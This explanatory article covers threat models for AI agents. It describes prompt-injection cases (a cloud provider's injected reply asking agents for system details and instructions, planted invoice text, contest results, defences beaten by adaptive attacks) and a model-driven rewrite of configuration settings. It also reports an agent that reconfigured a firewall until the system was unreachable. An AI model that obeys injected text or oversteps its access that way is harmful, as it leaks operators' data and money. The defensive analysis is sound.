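# Threat models for AI agents that run unattended, read untrusted input or share infrastructure

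## What it means to trust the operator and the infrastructure

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. The tools might search a mailbox, edit a file, run a shell command or fill in a web form. Because an agent acts with whatever passwords and permissions its user has given it, it raises the usual computer security questions of who might attack it and what would stop them.

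A threat model sets out what a system protects, who might attack it, what those attackers can do, and which parts the designers assume to be sound. Many agents come with a very short threat model, in which a single trusted person runs the agent on a machine they control. The operator, meaning the person or organisation that configures the agent and gives it its authority, is assumed to be honest, and the underlying hardware and software are assumed to be free of tampering. These assumptions are a sensible starting point for someone at a keyboard with their own files open. They fit less well once the agent reads text that strangers wrote, runs overnight unattended, or runs on a machine that other people also use.

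### The loop and the harness

A language model only produces text. To turn that text into action, a developer writes a program called a harness, which builds the requests sent to the model, runs its tools and decides what it may do. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues 30 decisions that go into a harness, and much of an agent's security depends on them.

Suppose the owner of a small firm wants an agent to deal with invoices. The firm is invented, though the chore is common enough. Eventually the agent should read the firm's email, check each invoice against the orders and prepare the payments. Its first version does less. It runs on the owner's own laptop, it works from two files that she typed herself (a list of orders and a list of amounts due), and she sits and watches. One run goes roughly like this:

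1. The harness sends the model a request containing her instruction, a description of the available tools and the conversation so far.
2. The model's reply asks for a tool call, say, to open the list of orders.
3. The harness checks whether that call may run, runs it, and adds the contents of the file to the conversation.
4. The harness sends the longer conversation back. The next reply asks for the list of amounts due, and a later one asks for a draft payment.
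5. When a reply contains no further call, the loop ends. The owner reads the draft and releases the money through her bank, which makes her confirm on her phone.

The loop needs some limit, since nothing in the model guarantees that it will finish; Joshi's own desktop harness stops after about 100 steps.

The model never accesses a file directly here. Its reply is what Joshi calls a request rather than a decision, and the harness can reject it. But whatever a tool returns is added to the same conversation as the owner's instruction, so a file's contents can influence the model's next reply just as the instruction can.

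Joshi marks six places where something enters the harness from a source it does not control: the model's output, content from tools and the web, project files, extensions, text from other agents, and events that start work when nobody is there. Each is a trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass between parties or components that are not trusted equally. In the first version of the invoice agent, only the model's output really crosses such a boundary, because the files come from the owner and she starts every run herself.

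### What goes into a threat model

A usable threat model covers the assets worth protecting, the adversaries who might want them, what those adversaries can do, and the trusted computing base, which is the set of components that must behave correctly for the security claims to hold.

*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a threat model for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people command through chat services. It considers three kinds of attacker, who aim to steal data, gain privileges or manipulate the agent's decisions. The first can only plant content that the agent will read, such as a web page or a file. The second distributes doctored plugins. The third is a legitimate user of a shared installation who tries to break into other users' data. The paper assumes that none of them can see inside the model while it runs or defeat the host's cryptographic login.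 Its trusted computing base includes the agent's core program, the hardware, the operating system, standard cryptography, the servers that run the model and the model's weights (the numbers set during training). The threat model excludes hardware side channels, network flooding and social engineering of people outside the system.

Joshi, by contrast, puts the model and everything it reads outside the trusted base. The two accounts concern different properties. Deng and colleagues assume that nobody has altered the weights. They cannot also assume that unaltered weights produce safe replies, because the attacks they demonstrate work against an intact model. Joshi's concern is the replies. If a threat model lists "the model" as trusted without specifying integrity or behaviour, it is unclear whether the replies are trusted, and most problems start with the replies.

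In the threat model for the invoice agent on the laptop, the assets are the firm's money, its suppliers' bank details, the accuracy of its books, and the passwords and private files stored on the same disk. The adversaries are outsiders who might steal the laptop or probe it over the network. They cannot give the model any text, because everything it reads comes from the owner, the harness or the model itself. The trusted base consists of the laptop, its operating system, the harness, the company that serves the model, and the bank. Having few adversaries and many trusted components is typical of personal software.

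### One person in four roles

The assumption that "the operator is trusted" covers several roles, which are divided into four below. This division is original analysis, not a scheme from the security literature.

- Somebody gives the instructions, and so defines what counts as the agent doing the right thing.
- Somebody watches, and can refuse a step or pull the plug.
- Somebody controls the machine, and with it the files, the credentials and the settings that restrict the agent.
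- Somebody keeps the record of what happened.

The assumption behind a personal agent is that one honest party fills all four roles and that nobody else can fill any of them, even briefly. This is very nearly true on the owner's laptop. When it is true, whole classes of security problems disappear, because they arise between people. The owner needs no protection from an agent that reads her files on her behalf, since she may read them anyway. She does not have to prove to anyone that she kept the log honestly. Changing the agent's settings is an exercise of her authority rather than an attack.

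Even when an agent runs on its owner's laptop, the model usually runs on somebody else's computers. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, notes that an OpenClaw agent typically relies on an outside model provider, and that messages, files and emails may go to that provider automatically as context. The owner controls the machine that runs the harness but not the one that produces the replies, so the provider belongs in her trusted base whether or not she has thought about it.

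OpenClaw runs plugins inside its central process and tells users to treat them as trusted code. Once the owner installs a plugin, its author can do anything the harness can do, so the owner shares control of the machine with someone they may not know.

Being in the room with an agent is also not always enough to supervise it. Joshi counts a stretch of work as watched when a person is there to answer questions, which is a good definition for a harness that asks them. If the agent never pauses for approval, a person sitting beside it can interrupt only what she notices in time.

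The assumption doesn't rule out accidents either. Deng and colleagues describe an agent that was asked for a basic security diagnostic and went on to change the firewall and restart services until nobody could reach the system. No attacker was involved, and each tool call looked defensible on its own. Even when the operator and infrastructure are trustworthy, the invoice agent can still misread a quantity and draft a payment for ten times the amount. In the laptop version, the main defence against such mistakes is the owner noticing them.

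### OpenClaw's single boundary

OpenClaw has published the single-person assumption as policy, in unusual detail. The project dates from November 2025 and, according to IMDA, began as a hobbyist's experiment. Its agents can run shell commands, read and write files, fetch web pages and send messages. A central process called the gateway authenticates callers, applies the rules on tool use and routes messages.

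OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports one trust boundary per gateway. Each boundary contains either a single operator or a team whose members trust each other, and preferably has its own operating-system account or machine. Everyone who can message a tool-enabled agent shares that agent's authority. Anyone who can edit the gateway's configuration counts as a trusted operator, however they got access. In terms of the four roles, whoever controls the machine automatically gains the right to give instructions.

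A list of findings that are "not vulnerabilities by design" follows from this. OpenClaw closes these kinds of report, among others, without action:

- chains that consist only of prompt injection (text in an agent's input that makes it act against its operator's intent) and bypass no policy, login or sandbox;
- claims that assume hostile users on one shared gateway;
- complaints that an authenticated operator can read sessions on the gateway;
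- weaknesses that matter only on a network, in a gateway that only the local machine can reach.

By the same reasoning, the default of running commands on the host without an approval prompt is "intentional UX" and not a flaw in itself.

If a hidden line in a supplier's message led the invoice agent to forward the order list to a stranger, the agent might be using only the permission it already had to read and send email. A report that described only this would fall into the first category and end as no-action, even though a stranger would have the firm's order list. The label covers only whether the software broke one of its documented boundaries, so an operator who takes it to mean the outcome is harmless has misunderstood it.

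OpenClaw does treat some findings about a manipulated model as vulnerabilities. The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) describes a flaw in a tool that lets an agent change the gateway's own settings. A manually maintained list named the settings the model must not change, but it wasn't kept up to date as the software gained new ones. A manipulated model with access to the tool could therefore rewrite rules on command execution, network traffic or the forwarding of credentials, and the changes would survive a restart. OpenClaw rated the flaw as high severity and, in version 2026.4.23, limited the agent to changing a few named settings. According to the advisory, the model "is not a trusted principal" in OpenClaw's security model. Within the single trust boundary around the people, OpenClaw therefore also defends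 a boundary between the operator and the model where the model could otherwise loosen its own restrictions.

OpenClaw's design follows the order "identity first, scope next, model last". The operator decides who may talk to the agent, then where and with which tools it may act, and only then considers the model, on the assumption that somebody can manipulate it. The main concern at that last stage is the blast radius, the harm still possible with all enforced controls in place. The order reflects OpenClaw's experience that most failures involve no clever exploit, only someone messaging the bot and the bot complying. It also puts controls that ordinary code can enforce ahead of the model, the one component whose behaviour nobody can guarantee. But checking senders does nothing about content, and OpenClaw concedes that injection can happen even when only the owner can message the agent.

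There is a decent case for drawing only one boundary. Anyone you would not trust with your own account gets a separate gateway, which is a simple rule to follow. Separation then relies on operating-system accounts and separate machines, which are far older and better understood than anything a young project could build into its chat layer. IMDA notes that standard protocols for fine-grained, role-based control of agents are still in development, so the field does not yet know how to keep hostile users apart within a single gateway.

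The other argument for this trust is usefulness. OpenClaw says on its security-programme site that shell access, messaging, file access and other capabilities make the product useful and also make security critical. An assistant that must ask before every command saves little work. IMDA accepts that users face a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, and asks only that they make it deliberately rather than through defaults they never looked at.

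Sources differ on how restrictive OpenClaw's defaults are. OpenClaw's *Security* overview describes them as conservative, which is mostly true of who can reach the agent. On a regular installation, the gateway accepts connections only from the local machine, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code. IMDA calls the configuration permissive by default, which is a fair description of what happens after access is granted, since commands run without asking for approval and sandboxing is optional. OpenClaw's own pages also conflict. Its programme site says commands are denied by default unless they are on an approved list, while the trust model describes the opposite. The trust model is more specific and therefore the better guide, but operators should check their own settings.

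OpenClaw acknowledges that no setup is "perfectly secure". If an operator turns on approval prompts, they help keep the agent within what she intended, but they do not cover every way an interpreter can load code. For people who host several customers, OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* prescribes a complete separate gateway for each. It adds that every customer must still trust the host and whoever runs it, and resisting a compromised host is not a goal. IMDA goes further, advising individuals not to use the open-source version for any financial transactions or install it on a primary device that holds sensitive data. Even if none of the assumptions failed, an invoice agent built on OpenClaw and running on the owner's laptop would go against both pieces of advice.

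### A probabilistic part in the trusted base

Security engineers prefer a trusted computing base that is small and predictable. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the no-execute bit, a hardware feature that marks a region of memory as data. The processor will not run anything in that region as code, whatever an attacker writes there. Other defences can rely on this because it always holds.

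A language model can't guarantee that it will follow a security policy. The same prompt can produce different replies, and training a model never to do something only creates a tendency to avoid it, which is stronger for some inputs than others. Christodorescu and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a memory defence built on a no-execute bit that works only with some probability. They see three problems. First, a model acting as a gatekeeper that refuses 99% of forbidden requests still allows 1%, which an attacker can look for. Second, engineers can prove that some conventional systems will always enforce a policy, but nobody can prove this for a model. Third, because a model computes over continuous quantities, attackers can search efficiently for inputs that look innocent and still get through.

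The 99% figure is illustrative, not measured. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after 69 attempts, and about 63% after 100. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better, and one who finds a wording that works can reuse it. An average success rate is therefore a poor measure of what a determined attacker can achieve, although it may fairly describe how often things go wrong by accident.

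Deterministic code can be flawed too, but its flaws can be repaired. IMDA cites a count of more than 400 published vulnerabilities in OpenClaw by late April 2026, over 100 of them rated high and more than 10 critical. When Joshi applied his own 30-item checklist to the harness he had built, 11 items held, 14 did not and 5 went untested. OpenClaw closed the hole for every input, including those nobody had thought of, by replacing its list of forbidden settings with a short list of permitted ones. Retraining a model against an attack, by contrast, only lowers the attack's success rate, so the next attacker may still succeed.

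Whether the model belongs to the trusted base depends on the claim. On the laptop, the claim "no money leaves the firm without the owner's consent" depends on the bank and the owner's phone, and it holds whatever the model outputs. (Without the phone the claim would be weaker. IMDA warns that an OpenClaw agent by default has the privileges of the account that installed it, and those can include saved logins.) But if the owner approves drafts without comparing the numbers, the claim "the draft carries the supplier's correct account number" depends on the model, which is then in the trusted base for that claim. A few lines of code that compare each account number with a stored list would remove it. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend this kind of check, against deterministic information from outside the model. Their example is SkillFence, which uses a person's browsing history and installed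 apps to correct a voice assistant's misunderstandings. They doubt that anyone can build provable defences on the model itself, and call the task "challenging—perhaps impossible".

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible view from software engineering. Conventional security relies on four assumptions: that developers can specify acceptable behaviour in advance, that testing before release can rule out unacceptable behaviour, that compromise is an exception, and that authority passes between clearly identified parties. Agents weaken all four. The paper suggests treating an agent as a partially trusted human delegate, limiting its authority and preparing to undo its mistakes. The comparison works well for the invoice agent. A sensible owner has a new bookkeeper draft payments for some time before letting him release any, and she can do this without first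 assessing his character.

### Three changes to the invoice agent

The laptop version is safe largely because the owner has to type in every amount, sit through every run and keep her own machine switched on, which also makes it not very useful. Three changes would give her the agent she wanted, but each would require her to give up one of her roles.

| Role | On the laptop | After the change |
|---|---|---|
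| Gives the instructions | The owner, in words and files of her own | Suppliers and strangers too, through the emails the agent reads |
| Watches | The owner, at the screen | Nobody, for most of the night |
| Controls the machine | The owner | Whoever administers the shared server |
| Keeps the record | The owner, on her own disk | The server's administrator, or the agent itself if it can write to the log |

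The agent first gets access to the firm's inbox. The invoices it reads there are untrusted input, meaning content that someone other than the operator could have written or altered. Only the owner is entitled to instruct the agent, but the model now also reads text written by other people.

Then she lets the agent run overnight so the drafts are ready by morning. This is an unwatched run, meaning that no one is present to answer questions or approve actions. The bank still requires her confirmation before any money moves, but other actions, such as replying to a supplier or changing an entry in the order list, happen hours before she could object.

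Finally, the owner moves the agent from the laptop to a rented server, where two of her employees can message it and other firms run their own agents. She is now one of several tenants, parties that share a system but whose data and authority should be kept separate. Her employees can direct an agent that holds her authority, and an administrator she has never met can read its files. If a payment goes wrong and she and a supplier disagree about why, the evidence will be a log on a machine that neither of them controls.

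## Untrusted input and prompt injection

Once the invoice agent can open the firm's inbox, anyone who knows the address can send text to the model. Separating spam from real mail doesn't show which text is safe. Whether input is untrusted depends on who could have written or altered it, not on how it looks, since an attacker can copy a logo and a polite tone. A secure connection doesn't make the text trustworthy either, because it identifies who delivered the text but not who wrote it or why.

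Input is untrusted when it has no authority to direct the agent, though most such input is honest. Agents use it constantly. For example, an agent must read the amount on an invoice to draft a payment. The supplier may state what he is owed, but he has no right to decide what the agent does next. The same applies to text from another agent, which may repeat something a stranger wrote.

### Three hard cases

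The text of an email from a supplier the firm has known for ten years is still untrusted, even if the mail server confirms the sending domain. An attacker may have taken over the supplier's mailbox, or an honest supplier may have forwarded a thread or attached a document that somebody else wrote.

Whether to trust a colleague's edit to a file in one's own repository (the store that holds a project's files and their history) depends on who operates the agent. If a firm operates it and has authorised the colleague to instruct it, her edit is the operator's own input. If one person operates the agent, the edit is untrusted, even though the file is on that person's disk and the colleague means well. Repositories also collect text from outsiders. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) let contestants in a public attack competition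 plant text in code comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed changes, because a real attacker could plausibly reach all of these.

The model learns what a tool does and how to call it from a description that the tool's developer usually writes. This text is untrusted by the definition, even though the agent must follow it to work. An operator can make it effectively her own instruction by reading it and storing a copy that nobody else can change. If she approves it without storing a copy, the developer can change it later. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes postmark-mcp, a tool package whose publisher released fifteen clean versions before adding a single line that leaked data. That line was program code, but the same kind of update could have changed a description.

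### A reply from a paid cloud service

The remaining case is a reply from a company that the operator pays, over a connection that her software has verified. In early December 2026, a developer who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX was querying his account with Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour of normal use, calls to the compute, database, billing and identity services began failing. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that some of the replies contained 7,153 bytes of English text addressed to an AI agent. The text was written as a request from an "analysis proxy" for information that his queries did not need: the computer's login name, the email address on his code commits, his public IP address, the agent's name and model, the location of his code repository, and the agent's task, instructions,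 limits and tools.

He sent nothing, and there is no evidence that any agent sent data. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any. On 2 December the company confirmed that the replies were its own and called them a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by an agent's high rate of calls. It promised to use such measures in future only on conclusive evidence of malicious use, and no longer in the form of prompts.

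The developer's own checks agree with the confirmation. He repeated the requests with a separate program, found a valid certificate for the provider's domain, and got the odd text only when a request carried the tool's exact identifying string. IT之家's *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入？*, a Chinese report on the same tests, adds that a generic web client also received the text if it used that string. These tests come from one person's machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. Part of the company's explanation is also unclear, because a single request with the right string brought the text back. That doesn't fit a rule about high call rates unless the earlier hour of heavy use had flagged his account.

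Alibaba Cloud recommends the tool for agents. Its documentation advertises output that AI agents can parse directly. Alibaba Cloud's *AI Mode* describes a setting that marks each request as coming from an agent, so the company's services can tell agents from people and could answer them differently.

Under the definition by authorship, the reply was untrusted input because Alibaba Cloud wrote it, not the operator. A rule that trusted authenticated, paid services would have accepted it. As far as anyone has shown, the reply was an attempted prompt injection by a legitimate supplier. The company's motive doesn't change that classification, because an agent that complied would have acted against its operator's intent whatever the data was for.

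Some defenders openly plant text to stop attacking agents. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) reports that the security company Tracebit put short passages in decoy credentials to trigger attacking agents' safety refusals. Over 152 runs with five models, the share of runs in which an agent completed at least one attack path fell from 91% to 15%. This works by the same mechanism as other prompt injection, but here the agent's operator is the intruder and the planted text helps the defender.

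Someone else's input can reach an agent even through the operator's own channel. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold Security found this problem in Claude for Chrome, a browser agent that starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks. The agent didn't check that the click came from the user, so another browser extension could forge one and have the agent read the user's mail.

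### One stream of tokens

Prompt injection is direct when the attacker communicates with the agent, for example through a customer chat window. It is indirect when the attacker's text arrives in content the agent fetches, which is the kind that threatens the invoice agent. A jailbreak is a related attack in which the user tries to bypass limits set by the model's designer, whereas an injection usually harms the user.

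The harness adds a fetched email to the same conversation as the owner's instruction. Three ordinary steps then let a line in that email turn into an action:

1. The harness puts markers between the parts of the request to show which is which.
2. Software converts everything, markers included, into one sequence of tokens, which are numbered fragments of text.
3. The model computes each new token from the whole sequence before it, so the words of the email help to determine which tool call, if any, comes next.

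No program establishes which parts of the input are commands and which are only data. The markers help because the model has been trained to treat the text after them differently. But this behavior is only learned, and an attacker can write text that imitates a marker or the style of a genuine instruction.

Databases once had a similar problem, in which a value typed into a web form could run as a command. Developers fixed this by sending the command and the values separately, so that the database never treats a value as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may therefore never be fixed as completely, and that defenders can at best hope to reduce its likelihood or impact.

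Prompt injection can also cause harm without a harmful tool call. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw AI Agent Flaws Could Enable Prompt Injection and Data Exfiltration* (2026) lists attacks that sway hiring decisions or get advertisements past automated review. A harness that inspects only tool calls would not detect these attacks.

### Instructions an agent has to follow

An agent that ignored every instruction it read would be safe from injection but of very little use. Agents need to be able to adjust their tasks because of what they find, which Christodorescu and colleagues call dynamic instruction following. Tool documentation is the clearest example, since its purpose is to change how the agent behaves. In another example, a user asks for a summary of an issue on GitLab, a site for software projects, and the agent also summarises a second issue because the first depends on it. Most users would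 be pleased to get the second summary even though they hadn't asked for it.

They argue that this differs from an attack in the source of the text that prompted the change and in the scope of the change. Suppose an invoice asks the payer to quote a reference number. The supplier is the right person to choose that number, and it affects one field of one draft, so the agent should comply. If the same invoice asks for a copy of the firm's order list, the scope is plainly wrong.

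A note saying that the supplier has changed banks is harder to judge. Suppliers do change banks, and the note affects only one field, but thieves send the same note. Since the real and fraudulent notes have the same scope, somebody has to check the provenance outside the email to distinguish them, for instance by phoning a number already on file. Dziemian and colleagues built their scenarios around this kind of inconspicuous harm. In one, an agent sorting urgent mail marks a message about a contract deadline as read, which is normal for a mail agent but could seriously harm the user.

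This problem is familiar in computer security from dynamic code loading, in which a running program fetches new code, as web pages and plugin systems routinely do. The usual defense is to put the new code inside a further boundary with limited permissions. Browsers use separate policies to restrict which outside scripts may load and which pages' data a script can read. They also isolate third-party content in frames and check that a script hasn't changed since the site's developer approved it. Android goes further by discouraging dynamic code loading.

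Christodorescu and colleagues find that agents lack two protections browsers have, because a browser can identify which address a script came from and enforce limits on what it does. The source of an instruction in an agent's context is hard to establish, since the harness can identify which tool returned a piece of text but seldom who wrote it. Instead of enforced limits, an agent has at best a model trained to rank the operator's instructions above those in fetched content, which it usually does correctly. Agents also have no equivalent of the site owner, who chooses what code a page includes. Users give agents incomplete tasks and expect them to find the rest, so banning found instructions, as Android tries to ban loaded code, would make agents much less useful.

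### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers have tried to make up for the missing boundary with defenses in and around the model. Some add prompts that mark off the trusted text or repeat the user's task. Some train the model on examples of attacks. Others put a separate detector before or after the model, or run a check whose details the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences covering all of these, some designed to stop jailbreaks and the rest to stop injection. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tailored their attacks to each defence. Their automated methods generate candidate texts, score them by how the protected system responds, then vary the promising ones and repeat. More than 500 people also attacked by hand in an online contest. Most of the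 original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Two prompting defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's stock attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four detectors missed more than 90% of the adapted attacks, and the fourth missed 71%. MELON, a hidden check, runs the model a second time on a harmless task and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear. The attack beat it 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

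A static test set, a fixed list of attacks, therefore understates the risk. Its attacks are old, and the defence's designers have often trained or tuned against the same list or a similar one. A real attacker chooses the wording after the defence exists. On a subset of scenarios where the static attacks never worked, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human contestants, taken together, succeeded every time.

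These figures are for a strong attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power, and they gave the search the detectors' confidence scores, which an outsider emailing the invoice agent wouldn't see. They tested whether each defence could be broken at all, and didn't measure how much effort a typical criminal would need. They still consider detectors worth having against unsophisticated attempts. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft using Spotlighting as one of several layers of defence.

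### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, has run two large contests in which the public attacks agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the one held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. They caused over 62,000 policy violations, and every model failed at least once on every target behaviour. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and indirect attacks, which reach the agent through content it fetches, succeeded in 27.1%. For actions that the agent's policy prohibited, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. The comparison is rough because contestants chose their own targets and methods and one category had no indirect attacks, but indirect attacks clearly succeeded more often.

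The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them. Models violated policy on 20% to 60% of behaviours with one query per behaviour, and the rate was close to 100% for most models after ten queries. Because these attacks had already worked, the results measure what someone with a good collection of attacks could do.

The later competition, which Dziemian and colleagues describe, dealt only with indirect injection. An attack had to cause the harmful action and, under a new condition, also leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer, which is often all that a user reads. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even on Opus 4.5, attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted.

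The contestants could see the conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom know that much, so the paper treats its rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The contestants couldn't, however, build up an attack over several exchanges.

Attacks also transferred between models. Those that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had broken the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One template, with small wording changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on whatever model is convenient and have a fair chance of it working on the one the invoice agent uses.

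The 27.1% rate in the 2025 contest and the 8.5% rate at worst in the next are not directly comparable, so they don't show that the problem shrank by two thirds. The contests used different models, scenarios and definitions of success. The 2025 contest also divided successes by user sessions, while the later one divided them by attempts. Dividing the 2025 contest's 62,000 violations by its 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%, close to the later contest's overall rate of 3.2%.

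### How many attempts

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the documents on testing that accompany a new model. These results mean little without knowing how many attempts the attacker had. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*, at least one of *k* attempts would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Results for four Anthropic models show how far real attempts depart from this formula. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. The figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, which quotes the system card of July 2026.

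| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 | 38% at 10, 99% at 100 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's indirect-injection test | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, the same test | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

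The last column is calculated, not taken from the sources. In every row, repeated attempts raise the success rate a great deal, but less than they would if the attempts were independent. This is probably because attacks succeed almost immediately in some scenarios and always fail in others. The success rate against the same model can therefore be accurately reported as 0.2% or 2.0%, depending on the number of attempts, and an agent that reads hundreds of messages a night allows more than 15.

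The success of prompt injection depends as much on the setting as on the number of attempts. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt on a graphical interface had a better than one-in-six chance of success. Safeguards around the model reduced the success rate over repeated attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. They were far more effective for Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, reducing the success rate per attempt from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat's account of the system card from May 2026.

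OpenAI instead reports a robustness score, where higher is better. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives GPT-6 Sol's October scores as 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. The corresponding failure rates are 0.01% and 2.87%, so indirect attacks were again more effective. The 2.87% and Anthropic's 2.0% within 15 attempts come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the two models.

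AI models are easier to compare when an outside party runs the same tests on all of them. In December 2026 Gray Swan launched a public tracker, which it says it funds independently. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. It places Anthropic's models close behind Gemini. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

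### Structural flaw or shrinking problem

Many security researchers hold that injection is a structural flaw that follows from how language models work and that better training can't remove. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, takes this view in its 2026 report on agents and traces the problem to the single token stream. According to Help Net Security, OWASP links injection to six of the ten categories in its list of the main risks for agentic applications. The report's 2025 edition had collected plausible threats, while the 2026 edition cites published vulnerabilities and breach reports for nearly every category. The mapping shows how many kinds of failure injection can lead to, but it doesn't count incidents, so it can't by itself support the claim that injection causes most failures in production.

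OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But the article mainly reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios when it ran in Anthropic's own software. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

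Training methods have changed too. Nasr and colleagues observed that adversarial training had made image models truly robust only when the attacks were developed inside the training loop, and only against the kinds of attack used there. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes work in that direction, using self-play to train an automated attacker to find weaknesses before release. OpenAI says it needed the attacker partly because its latest models scored so well on the common robustness tests that the tests could measure little further improvement.

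A test that records no successful attacks can miss attacks that work. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm. It covered Auto Mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which replaces approval prompts with an automatic safety check. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attack. Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, then designed an attack specifically for that target and succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of tries.

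Both results can be right. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 4% of such attacks working. Running each scenario ten times hardly lowers that figure, because the repeats are not new scenarios. The calculation also doesn't cover Rehberger's attack, because he looked for a weakness and built the attack around it.

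The structural argument explains why nobody can promise a rate of zero, but not how far above zero the rate will be. All the models in Gray Swan's tracker take instructions and data in one stream, yet their results differ by a factor of about 40, so training and safeguards must account for much of the difference. A well-defended model would protect the invoice agent from most of the crude attempts that reach an ordinary inbox. The evidence doesn't show that it would stop an attacker who had studied the firm's set-up and could keep sending messages. To guard against that kind of attacker, practitioners turn to limits outside the model, such as Meta's Rule of Two, which restricts the powers an unsupervised agent may combine, or designs that track where information flows.

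## What a hijacked agent can do with its access

An email that fools the model does damage only through the tool calls that follow, and those are limited to the access the agent already has. If an attacker takes over an agent that can only read a single folder, the result is at worst a misleading summary. The invoice agent can open the firm's order list and its suppliers' bank details and send email in the firm's name, so the same attack could cost the firm money.

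Training and detectors make a successful injection less likely, while limiting the agent's authority reduces the damage it can do. An operator can estimate that damage by assuming that the attacker chooses every tool call and listing what would still go through. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests defences on this assumption by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, so the outcome depends mainly on enforcement outside the model. Some of the attacks fail even against an undefended agent, for example because it hasn't yet loaded the data they target.

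### The confused deputy

This problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler on a commercial timesharing system. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there, and the same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. That user had no right to write to it, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the company lost its billing records.

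The compiler's code was correct until the company gave the program an extra permission. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having no way to keep its own authority separate from the user's. His remedy is a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. If the compiler had required a capability for the output file, the user could not have supplied one for the billing records, because he didn't have it.

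The invoice agent is the owner's deputy. A supplier can't open the order list, but he can mention it in an email to the agent, which can open it. The agent is also easier to misdirect than the compiler was, because the compiler's user could choose only a file name, while an email can influence which action the agent takes. The agent typically has only the owner's authority and uses it for every request, wherever the request came from.

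*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, gave the first formal definition of a program free of confused deputy attacks. The paper relates this definition to information-flow integrity, the property that untrusted data cannot influence things that should depend only on trusted data. Some newer agent designs enforce a version of that property.

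### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

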